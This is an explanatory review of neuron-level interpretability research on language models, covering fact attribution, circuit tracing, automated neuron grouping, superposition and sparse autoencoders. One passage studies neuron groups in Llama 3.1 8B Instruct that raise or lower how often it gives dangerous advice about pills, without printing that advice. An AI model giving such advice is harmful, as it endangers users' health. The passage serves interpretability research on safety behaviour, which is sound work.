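Huang and colleagues argue that single facts cannot be localised, but that features shared by a set of prompts can be. They first compared 1,000 pairs of prompts that set different tasks for the same sum, such as "provides the correct answer for 1+1=?" and "programs Python code for 1+1=?". The overlap in neurons within a pair was 15.6%. Across all 1,000 prompts with the same task, the overlap was still 7.3% for calculation and 8.6% for programming, even though a neuron had to recur on every prompt to count.

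They then averaged integrated-gradients scores over hundreds of prompts from a dataset and kept the neurons whose scores were furthest from the average. They call these commonality neurons. Depending on the model and dataset, the method selected between 0.08% and 0.28% of feedforward neurons. To test whether the selection was stable, they split each dataset in half and compared the neurons selected from each half. For school mathematics problems in Llama 2 7B, the two selections overlapped by 96.4%.

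This figure is not comparable to the 37.3% for reworded facts, although Huang and colleagues set them side by side. It comes from comparing averages over hundreds of prompts, while the 37.3% comes from comparing pairs of individual prompts. Averaging removes most of the variation from prompt to prompt, so almost any score would be more stable between two halves of a dataset than between two prompts. A fairer test would average the scores for one fact over hundreds of rewordings, then check whether two halves of those rewordings select the same neurons.

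The neurons do matter to the model. Zeroing those for a dataset on recognising emotions lowered accuracy on that task from 17.6% to 3.4% in Llama 2 7B, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 17.5%. But it is less clear that they represent separate capabilities:

- The neurons for emotions overlapped by 43% with those for judging film reviews, a closely related task, and by 40% with those for mathematics.
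- Zeroing the mathematics neurons lowered accuracy on emotions by 16 percentage points, slightly more than the 14 points from zeroing the emotion neurons themselves.

The lists of mathematics and programming neurons overlapped by only 15%, so they reflect the kind of text to some extent. They also seem to contain many neurons that the model needs for almost any task.

### Long answers

Most of these studies use answers of one or a few tokens, whose probability can be traced to neurons. A longer answer, such as an explanation of how enzymes work, has no single token to trace. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) therefore turns such questions into multiple choice and has the model give only the letter of the right option. It uses several prompt templates and shuffles the options so that neurons for a particular letter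 don't dominate the results.

Their method, QRNCA, scores neurons by integrated gradients and collects the high-scoring ones for each question into a cluster. It then multiplies each neuron's score by

log(number of clusters / (number of clusters that contain the neuron + 1))

With 552 questions, a neuron that appears in nine clusters gets a weight of log(552/10) = 4.0, while one that appears in 551 gets a weight of zero. The method also removes the most common neurons, many of which promote option letters or words such as "and" and "the".

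Chen, Dejl and Toni tested the selected neurons in Llama 2 7B by changing their activations and dividing the effect on the question itself by the effect on questions from unrelated fields. A ratio of 1 means the neurons matter no more to their own question than to unrelated ones. On questions from six school subjects, suppressing neurons chosen by an adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method gave a ratio of 1.0. Suppressing those chosen by QRNCA gave 5.6, or 1.8 if the selection included the common neurons. On short factual questions in six languages, the older method had a ratio of 1.8 and QRNCA had 36.0.

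So most of the improvement came from discarding neurons that many questions share, which suggests that uncorrected lists contain many of them. Because the comparison questions come from other fields, a high ratio could mean that the neurons are specific to biology, or to Arabic, rather than to one question. The neurons also help the model choose the right letter, and writing out the answer may involve different neurons. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model often gives a fact correctly in one format but not in another.

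### Reading the steps of recall

Even if many neurons take part in recalling a fact, it might still be possible to say what each contributes. Nanda and colleagues tried to do this in *Fact Finding* (2023), where they studied how the open model Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They failed to break the process into steps readable from individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap cite this work as one reason interpretability researchers moved away from neurons.

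In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap revisited the problem by looking at what each neuron adds to the output. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. They concluded that a model recalls facts through several paths, which are readable even though they are spread out. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that a second set of layers can often supply the same answer.

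Suppose one neuron adds 2 to the logit of every Irish city, and another adds 2 to the logit of every capital. Dublin gains 4, while Cork and London gain 2 each, so the model answers Dublin. Both neurons are easy to interpret, but neither specifically links Ireland to its capital. A real model could use dozens of such neurons, and removing a few of them would not change the answer.

This doesn't fully answer the question that Nanda and colleagues could not answer. Knowing that a neuron represents basketball explains what happens after it fires, but a step-by-step account of recall must also explain how the tokens of an athlete's name activate it. "Related to the fact" is also a fairly loose standard, because on a prompt about Ireland, many neurons that have no effect on the answer may also represent Irish things.

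### Where the neurons are

Reports of where attributed neurons lie seem to conflict, but the studies scored neurons for different things.

| Study | Model | What the neurons affect | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | BERT | The answer, scored at the blank | Top layers |
| Chen and colleagues, degenerate neurons | GPT-2, Llama 2 7B | The answer | Middle and final layers |
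| Cao and colleagues | Multilingual tests | The answer in several languages | Many in the last few layers |
| Chen, Dejl and Toni | Llama 2 7B | The choice of option in a school subject | Middle layers |
| Yona and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Recognition of a name, scored at its last token | First six of 28 layers |

Neurons that help the model recognise a subject are in early layers, and those that make a particular answer more likely tend to be in late layers. A fact can depend on both. In Llama 2 7B, the common neurons that QRNCA removes are concentrated in the top layer, so studies that don't remove them may overstate how much a fact depends on that layer. Neurons for particular languages are more scattered across layers, which Chen, Dejl and Toni take as a sign that the model uses linguistic knowledge at every stage.

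In a mixture-of-experts model, each neuron belongs to an expert as well as a layer. Rewording a question can route it to different experts, so differences between wordings could come from the routing as well as from the neurons' responses. Masking tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that facts are more spread out in these models than in dense ones, though they compared only one pair of models.

inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for ordinary text, without looking at facts in particular. The test keeps the most active neurons on each token, zeroes the rest, and allows the model's prediction error to rise by 2.9%. Among the dense Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed about 12% of the neurons in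 its active experts. These counts are probably higher than necessary, because a neuron's activation is a poor guide to how much it matters. Many of the neurons will also be doing work that has nothing to do with recalling a fact, such as keeping the sentence grammatical.

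## Can a small set of neurons account for a whole behaviour?

A ranking by attribution score shows which neurons matter most for an output, but not how many of them a behaviour needs or how they work together. To find out, researchers turn the ranking into a circuit. For feedforward neurons, the steps are usually these:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the gap between the logits of "are" and "is".
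2. Score every neuron at every token position.
3. Keep the neurons that score above a threshold.
4. Score the connections between them.
5. Group neurons that seem to do the same job, and describe each group.
6. Change the neurons' activations and see whether the output changes as the descriptions predict.

To score a connection, Arora and colleagues use RelP to estimate how much of a later neuron's activation comes from an earlier neuron. They then calculate

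connection score = (part supplied by the earlier neuron / later neuron's activation) × later neuron's attribution score

Suppose the later neuron has an activation of −4, of which the earlier neuron supplies −1, and the later neuron adds 0.8 to the answer's logit. The connection's score is (−1 / −4) × 0.8 = 0.2. Dividing by the activation gives the score the right sign even when, as here, a neuron supports the answer through a negative activation.

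### Subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues ran the subject-verb tests described earlier on Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates. The simplest is "The parents", followed by "are". A harder one is "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete" rather than the closer word "managers".

Arora and colleagues compared several kinds of unit, including a feedforward layer's neuron activations and the coordinates of the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies usually used these output coordinates as the baseline when testing learned features. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. The researchers think this is because neurons form a privileged basis and output coordinates don't. Attribution scores also vary more among neurons, so the few highest-scoring ones account for more of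 the total.

The researchers also compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a few active features at a time. When they scored units by integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With RelP, this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 at each token position, came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neuron circuits were also smaller than those of the other units when the scoring used a baseline of zero instead of a contrasting sentence.

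The results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits of output coordinates (about 100 times smaller in the 2-billion-parameter model), and they came close to the SAEs. Using an SAE with four times as many features made little difference.

These tests replaced only the feedforward neurons outside the circuit and left the attention layers running. The 200 neurons can therefore stand in for the feedforward part of the computation, but attention still has to carry the subject's number to the verb's position. The circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" fits this division. At "secretaries", it contains mostly middle-layer neurons that respond to singular or plural nouns. At "cars", just before the verb, it contains neurons in very late layers that respond to verb forms.

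The connections were harder to reduce. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. Their best method reached just over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections, or roughly 100 per neuron. The method counted only an earlier neuron's direct influence on a later one, ignoring paths through feedforward neurons in between. A few hundred neurons may be enough for the behaviour, but a diagram with 100,000 connections is far too large for a person to read.

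### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" seems to require two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already used learned features to trace how one of the company's models answers this question. Arora and colleagues used neurons to trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model, answers it.

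They used the sum of the five highest logits as the output and kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of it. Using the sum also gives credit to neurons that raise all five logits equally. They excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every circuit they traced, at many token positions. They then picked 23 of the remaining 257 neurons for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these 23 into six groups.

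| Group | Neurons | Examples of what the neurons respond to | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals in several languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | States in several languages; statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "capital" | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" | Yes |

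To steer a group, the researchers multiplied all its activations by the same number, chosen for each group from the range −4 to 4. Steering five of the groups changed the top answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group had no such effect, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information or because the model doesn't need these neurons to answer this question.

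A multiplier of −4 reverses a neuron's effect and makes it four times as strong, and choosing the best multiplier for each group makes a change easier to find. In a second experiment, the researchers used less extreme multipliers, from 0 to 2. They applied these to the activation of the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions in their dataset. On most questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

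This suggests that the model has identified the state and that the neuron helps it get from the state to its capital. The neuron can't supply the specific answer "Austin", because it has the same role in questions with other answers. It resembles the hypothetical neuron described earlier that promotes every capital, except that this one often determines whether the model names a capital at all.

### Hand-picked neurons and misleading descriptions

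The 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257 that the tracing found. Arora and colleagues chose them based on their descriptions, and the six groups match categories from the Anthropic study. Anyone who searches that many neurons for known categories is likely to find some that fit. The steering results show that most of the groups can affect the answer, but not that the 23 neurons are enough to produce it or that the other 234 are unimportant. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

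The descriptions come from the database by Choi and colleagues, and they can leave out what a neuron does in a particular task. Arora and colleagues also had the model solve 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 contributes almost exclusively when the sum ends in 1. Given one random problem whose sum ends in 1 and another whose sum doesn't, the neuron's attribution score is higher for the first problem in 99.9% of cases. Its description is about the word "and" before lists, so someone choosing neurons by their descriptions would have passed over it.

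The researchers labelled each problem with the last digit of its sum and looked for neurons whose scores followed the label. They found strong matches for all ten digits. As a check, they ran the same search for sums with a given remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found almost nothing except one neuron for 2 and one for 5, the factors of 10. If the last-digit matches were only a product of searching through many neurons, the search should have found similar ones for 3 or 7.

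A third test used 54 questions about opposites, such as "What is the opposite of big?", in nine languages. The circuits had hundreds of neurons specific to one language and dozens specific to a word or to a quality such as temperature. But no single neuron represented "opposite" across all the questions, as neuron 8079 seemed to do for "capital". So even in simple tasks with one-word answers, not every step has an obvious neuron.

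### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

In April 2026, Arora and colleagues published ADAG, a system that does the grouping and describing without a person. It gives each neuron two lists for every prompt. One records how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next tokens. Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar:

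similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the similarity between the two neurons' input lists and b is the similarity between their output lists, with negative values counted as zero. If two neurons both respond to "Dallas" but one promotes "Texas" and the other suppresses it, b is negative, so their overall similarity is zero however close their inputs are. ADAG averages the similarities over prompts and groups the neurons with a standard clustering algorithm. A person still chooses the number of groups.

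When ADAG sorted neurons into 64 groups on the questions about capitals, almost no two neurons in the same group had opposite effects on all the candidate answers. With k-means, a common clustering method, 10.3% of pairs did. But ADAG's groups are not sharply separated. They averaged only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares a neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group.

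ADAG traces influence across the whole prompt because nearby text explains a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. That finding comes from 128 random neurons in each layer and excludes the marker that opens each text, which received most of the credit in later layers. A neuron's effect on the output can also be distant. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a next-token prediction was at an earlier position in the text.

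ADAG describes a group by adapting the method of Bills and colleagues to the group's two lists and keeping the draft description with the highest correlation. On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, ADAG's descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77, and a human expert's scored 0.78. For descriptions of a group's effects on the output, ADAG scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. Part of that lead may come from ADAG being able to pick the best of 20 drafts by the same score used in the comparison.

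Without any hand-picking of neurons, ADAG found groups with clear effects on the Dallas question. The labels in the table are its own.

| Group set to zero | Most likely answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| (none) | Austin 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

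Zeroing most of the other groups barely changed the answer. On a question whose right answer was Atlanta, the model preferred "Georgia" whichever group the researchers zeroed, except one labelled "state name bias". Without that group, it preferred "Atlanta", by 43.6% to 34.0%, which suggests that the group was pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

In the larger Qwen3 32B, zeroing a single group labelled "Austin Dallas capital" had an even stronger effect, cutting the probability of "Austin" from almost 100% to 2.6%. But the labels are not very stable. Arora and colleagues elsewhere call Llama's "not southern capitals" group "not major capitals", which would suggest a different role.

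### Several neurons doing the same job

ADAG had less success in controlling addition. It divided the neurons into 256 groups, and the researchers zeroed or doubled each group that took part in answering 18 + 24. The model's top answer was always 42, with a probability of at least 70%. The researchers changed only one group at a time, so the remaining groups may have been enough to produce the answer.

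*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that take part in ordinary sums and in questions about hours, months and weekdays. How well these neurons can stand in for the whole layer depends on how the question is worded. On one wording of a question about hours, the model was right 86% of the time. Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered this to 48%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer, more than 14,000, lowered it only to 79%. On a wording about flight times, zeroing the other neurons lowered accuracy from 39% to 20%.

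Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, show how multiple neurons can contribute to the same function. Without choosing a task in advance, they recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, then searched for groups of neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance.

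One of the groups has six neurons, each in a different layer, and promotes, after "an", words that begin with a vowel. The researchers tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They used KL divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change and is 0 if they stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, a large change. Keeping them and removing nearly all the other 86,010 neurons in those layers gave only 0.053.

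A follow-up test on 100 prompts left only the six neurons and four others active in those layers. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, even when it was the most powerful one, which could produce most of the behaviour by itself. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore make all six look unimportant, as with the redundant pair in the earlier example. Not all groups have this redundancy. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

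The other four neurons are among those that score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts, whatever the text is about. Three of them are also among the 12 that Arora and colleagues excluded by hand from the Dallas circuit. We learn little about any particular task from such neurons, but a circuit may still not work without them.

### How many predictions small groups explain

Shilov and colleagues also measured how often the groups explain a prediction, using ten million new prompts. They counted a prompt if a group of up to 128 neurons passed three tests within at least one layer:

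- Removing the group changes the prediction substantially.
- Removing nearly all the neurons in the layer does too.
- Keeping the group and removing nearly all the others leaves the prediction much the same.

At least one group passed on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. The share falls to 3.3% if a group has to pass across at least 12 layers at once. Even then, the group accounts only for the feedforward neurons in those layers, while attention and the remaining layers work as usual.

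Most of the groups do simple things. A language model sorted many of them by function and classed 42% as completing common phrases, such as "each other", 20% as suppressing particular words, and only 3.7% as doing retrieval and computation. The researchers warn that these labels may be inaccurate. They also say their method probably misses some groups, because it looks only at the last token position and assigns each neuron to just one group per pass. The true figure could therefore be higher than 10.3%, but so far small groups that explain a prediction are the exception.

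### Longer and less predictable behaviour

Circuit tracing starts from a particular token, but a complex behaviour may not have an obvious one. Arora and colleagues faced this problem when they studied what a model infers about its user, because the inference had no fixed position in the text. They had users describe themselves, then made the model state its inference by beginning its reply with a biography form whose next entry was the user's gender. The tracing found relevant neurons, but the researchers call the test relatively contrived. In ordinary conversation, a model may use such an inference without stating it.

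Arora and colleagues used ADAG on a more realistic case, a prompt that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about taking pills. They traced about 150 rewordings of the prompt from the last position before the reply and divided the neurons into 20 groups. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 replies to the original prompt.

| Group (number of neurons) | Harmful replies when zeroed | When doubled |
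|---|---|---|
| "Pills safety redirect" (13) | 88% | 20% |
| "Ridiculous-to-introductory" (23) | 12% | 90% |
| "Medication safety deflection" (23) | 0% | 38% |

The first group responds to the word "pills" and seems to make the model more cautious. The second responds to the word "ridiculous", which the user applies to the model's earlier advice, and makes harmful replies more likely. The third is labelled as deflecting unsafe requests, but removing it eliminated harmful advice, the opposite of what the label suggests. Some of the changes also disrupted the model more generally. For example, zeroing the first group raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%.

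A few dozen neurons can strongly influence whether the model gives harmful advice. But this doesn't explain the whole behaviour, because the tracing ends before the first word of the reply and doesn't cover how the model composes the rest.

Another approach is to train models to have simpler circuits. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes models trained to have far fewer connections between neurons. For simple behaviours, these models contain small, understandable circuits that are enough to produce the behaviour. OpenAI sees "a long path" from there to explaining the complex behaviour of its most powerful models.

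## Are single neurons the right unit, if many respond to unrelated things?

A circuit made of neurons is easy to understand only if each neuron does something a person can name. Many neurons seem not to, because they are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several apparently unrelated things. For several years, most interpretability researchers explained this by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. If so, researchers need to find better units before they attribute anything. But in October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, and at Anthropic argued that most neurons are readable.

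### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two gated neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and the model has to keep track of three concepts: cats, taxes and Tuesdays. It can't give each concept its own neuron, but it can give each its own direction in the plane of the two activations, with 120 degrees between any two:

cats = (1, 0), taxes = (−0.5, 0.87), Tuesdays = (−0.5, −0.87)

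A later layer can read a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

| The text is about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for cats | Reading for taxes | Reading for Tuesdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesdays | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cats and taxes | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
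| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when only one concept is present. When two are present, each reads at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If the concepts occur independently and each appears in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in about 0.03% of texts. That share rises to 50% if each concept appears in half of all texts.

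Both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 1 is positive for cats and negative for taxes and Tuesdays. An attribution method would rank it first on a text about cats, but zeroing it to remove cats would also lower the reading for taxes from 1 to 0.75.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one explanation for it, and gives three others. In one of them, the network has enough neurons for its concepts, but the concepts don't line up with individual neurons. If two neurons represented cats as (1, 1) and taxes as (1, −1), both neurons would respond to both concepts. But half the sum of their activations would give the exact strength of cats, and half the difference would give that of taxes.

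### From neurons to learned features

In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks can learn arrangements like the one in the table, with many more concepts than dimensions. Evidence from language models seemed to fit this result. Shone and Dunlap cite several studies in which neurons fired on unrelated inputs, including a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It takes a layer's activations h and computes a longer list of numbers, called features:

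f = σ(Wh + b)

Here W and b are learned, and σ sets small values to zero. A second matrix rebuilds h from f. Training adjusts the SAE so that the rebuilt activations stay close to the originals while only a few features are active at a time. In the two-neuron example, an SAE could learn one feature for each of the three directions. On a text about taxes, only the tax feature would be active, and multiplying its value by its direction would give back (−0.5, 0.87).

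In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break neurons down into features. They argued that features were better units than neurons, and much of the field followed them.

### Features against neurons on facts

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether features are also better than neurons for studying facts. They argue that neurons must be polysemantic because models know more facts than they have neurons. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has about 230,000 feedforward neurons and learned from about two trillion tokens. But a model can know more facts than it has neurons without superposition, because different combinations of neurons for shared properties, such as being an Irish city or a capital, can represent different facts.

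The researchers used existing SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and facts from ParaRel. They zeroed the features or neurons selected for each fact and measured the relative drop in the right answer's probability. The interpretability score in the table is the correlation between actual activations and GPT-4o mini's predictions of them, similar to the score Bills and colleagues used.

| Unit | Fall in the answer's probability, Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Interpretability score, 2B | 9B |
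|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the feedforward layer | 85% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features of the feedforward activations | 73% | 78% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 42% | 55% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Neurons | 45% | 43% | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Features of the residual stream had an advantage because the stream also holds the output of attention and all earlier layers. Features of the feedforward activations are a fairer comparison because they re-express the same numbers that the neurons produce, and they still did much better than neurons. However, zeroing a feature, unlike zeroing a neuron, meant replacing the original activations with a version rebuilt without the feature, so any error in the rebuilding could have added to the damage.

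Chen and colleagues also ranked units by activation and zeroed them one at a time. Zeroing the top feature of the stream lowered the answer's probability by about 60%, three times as much as zeroing the top neuron. But ranking by activation puts neurons at a disadvantage, as Yu and Ananiadou's comparison showed.

The researchers also tested how specific the units were by giving the models sets of 2,591 facts and varying the share that came from five chosen relations. Features associated with those relations became more active on average as the share rose. The neurons were active even when no fact came from those relations, and their average activation changed little. This is better evidence that neurons are polysemantic, at least for the kinds of fact in ParaRel.

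Finally, Chen and colleagues tried to erase private data. They trained the models on 1,500 invented facts, such as a person's Social Security number, each in six wordings. To erase a fact using neurons, they set the output vectors of the selected neurons to zero. To erase it using features, they worked out which neurons each feature drew on and zeroed only some of the weights. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

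| Test after erasure | Using features | Using neurons |
|---|---|---|
| No longer gives the private fact | 81% | 62% |
| No longer gives it when the question is reworded | 77% | 25% |
| Still answers unrelated questions correctly | 60% | 19% |
| Change in perplexity on general text | 13% | 37% |

Features did better on every measure. But after the neuron edit, the model still answered 75% of the reworded private questions and only 19% of the unrelated ones, so the edit may have damaged unrelated knowledge more than its target. That suggests the neurons were poorly chosen. The two methods also changed the weights in different ways, and the feature method could leave part of an output vector intact. The comparison therefore shows that this feature method beat this neuron method, but not that features are the right unit.

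### The case against autoencoders

An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, and any explanation in terms of its features leaves out whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. In the two-neuron example, a text about both cats and taxes produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). If the SAE uses the readings in the table as its feature values, it rebuilds (0.25, 0.43), half of the original.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the size of this error in large models. Replacing one layer's activations with a leading SAE's reconstruction typically made the model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Bushnaq thought many people underestimated the problem because papers reported the rise in prediction error on a linear scale.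 A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the error takes more and more compute as it falls.

Leo Gao, who has worked on SAEs at OpenAI, basically agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also thought the claim seemed true, but said it is hard to convert error into compute accurately and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. The estimate is from 2024, and newer SAEs may lose less.

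The features an SAE finds also depend on how many the researcher asks for. Chen and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with between 9,216 and 73,728 features per layer. As the number grew, features split into finer ones. For example, a single feature for months might become twelve features, one for each month. The finer features stayed in the same regions of the model as the original ones, which the researchers took as a sign of stability. But because features split, the number of units behind an answer, and the score of each, depend partly on the number of features the researcher chose.

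Each new setting requires training another SAE, which takes a lot of compute, whereas neurons are already part of the model. Features also have no weights of their own in the language model, so editing a fact requires translating the features back into the model's weights. Chen and colleagues consider their own method for this suboptimal.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists SAEs among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A readable feature may therefore reflect the text or the SAE's own training rather than something the language model has learned. Readable neurons should be checked for this too, since a network with random weights could also contain neurons that fire on similar texts.

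### A working hypothesis about neurons

Arora and colleagues had already weakened one argument for SAEs by finding that circuits of neurons could be about as small as circuits of SAE features. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further in October 2026. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition in image models, but he has come to think that he and others misread it. He presents his essay as an informal "working hypothesis" that also applies to language models.

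In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with trillions of parameters.

Two results from 2023 were much less encouraging. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. When Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used automated descriptions to study GPT-2 XL, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by their most generous measure. These studies used different models, tools and standards from the new audits, so the rise to 90% doesn't measure how much clearer neurons have become.

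Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The tool used to judge a neuron can also make it look less coherent than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on a single score and says he kept the number partly because early reviewers wanted one.

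Cammarata cares more about why different things share a neuron. Under superposition, the grouping is close to arbitrary. A neuron might respond to both cats and taxes only because the two rarely occur together, so knowing that it responds to cats doesn't help predict that it responds to taxes. He thinks most apparent polysemanticity has another cause, which he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's responses branch out to related things during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" but is connected to it through "diy".

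This explanation is easy to apply too freely, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. Stronger evidence comes from following neurons through training. If the explanation is right, the response to "diy" should develop before the response to "do it yourself". Cammarata says this pattern has held wherever he has looked. A fuller test would choose neurons at random and have people propose the chains before seeing the order in which the responses developed.

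Superposition may also occur in the residual stream and not in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives four reasons to expect this:

- The residual stream has a much greater need to compress information. In Llama-7B, for example, about 352,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 coordinates.
- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, like the half-strength readings in the two-neuron example.
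- Correcting those errors would probably cost the model more than it gained.
- A Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into simpler parts found fewer active parts in the feedforward layers than there are neurons.

If Linsefors is right, attribution to feedforward neurons can work even though the individual coordinates of the residual stream are hard to interpret. The first three reasons are about what training should favour, so they are less direct evidence than the count of active parts.

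### Neurons with several modes

In November 2026, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire published a more detailed study of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They mainly asked what role each neuron plays in the model's computation, and secondarily whether the texts that activate it are about similar things.

Researchers have described a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive it on a given text and which later neurons use its output. They group texts with similar traces, and each group is a mode. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most of the neurons they studied had either one mode or one that was responsible for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The others had only a few important modes.

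Modes can distinguish cases that a list of topics would confuse. A neuron that detects when a measurement is about to appear might fire on both recipes and chemistry papers. A list of topics would make it look polysemantic, but it could have a single mode if the same earlier and later neurons were involved in both cases. Another neuron might fire only on texts about Colorado but have two modes, one that helps name the state and another that helps name its sports teams.

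The number of modes depends on how similar two traces must be to count as one mode, so it is no more absolute than the number of meanings. Having one mode also doesn't mean having one narrow meaning. A neuron with two modes has the same output vector in both, so unless its activation changes sign, it adds the same direction to the residual stream, and later layers must use other information there to tell the modes apart. To interpret a high attribution score for the Colorado neuron, one must therefore check which mode the neuron is in. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

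### How well descriptions predict a neuron

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. In one of three tests of these descriptions, a language model used them to tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy for a specialised neuron, such as one that fires on Colorado, because random text will rarely mention the state. It would be harder to tell which of several passages about neighbouring states activates the neuron.

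Predictions based on a neuron's description can also be highly accurate yet include many false alarms if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, and the predictions are right for 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. They correctly identify 95 of the 100, but also include 495 passages on which the neuron doesn't fire. The neuron therefore fires on only 16% of the passages where it is predicted to.

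The second test predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Replacing strong activations with the predicted ones repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, where 100% is the most the method could have repaired. This test is more demanding than telling passages apart, because the predictions have to be accurate enough to work in the model. It covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues found that these account for most of a neuron's influence on later layers.

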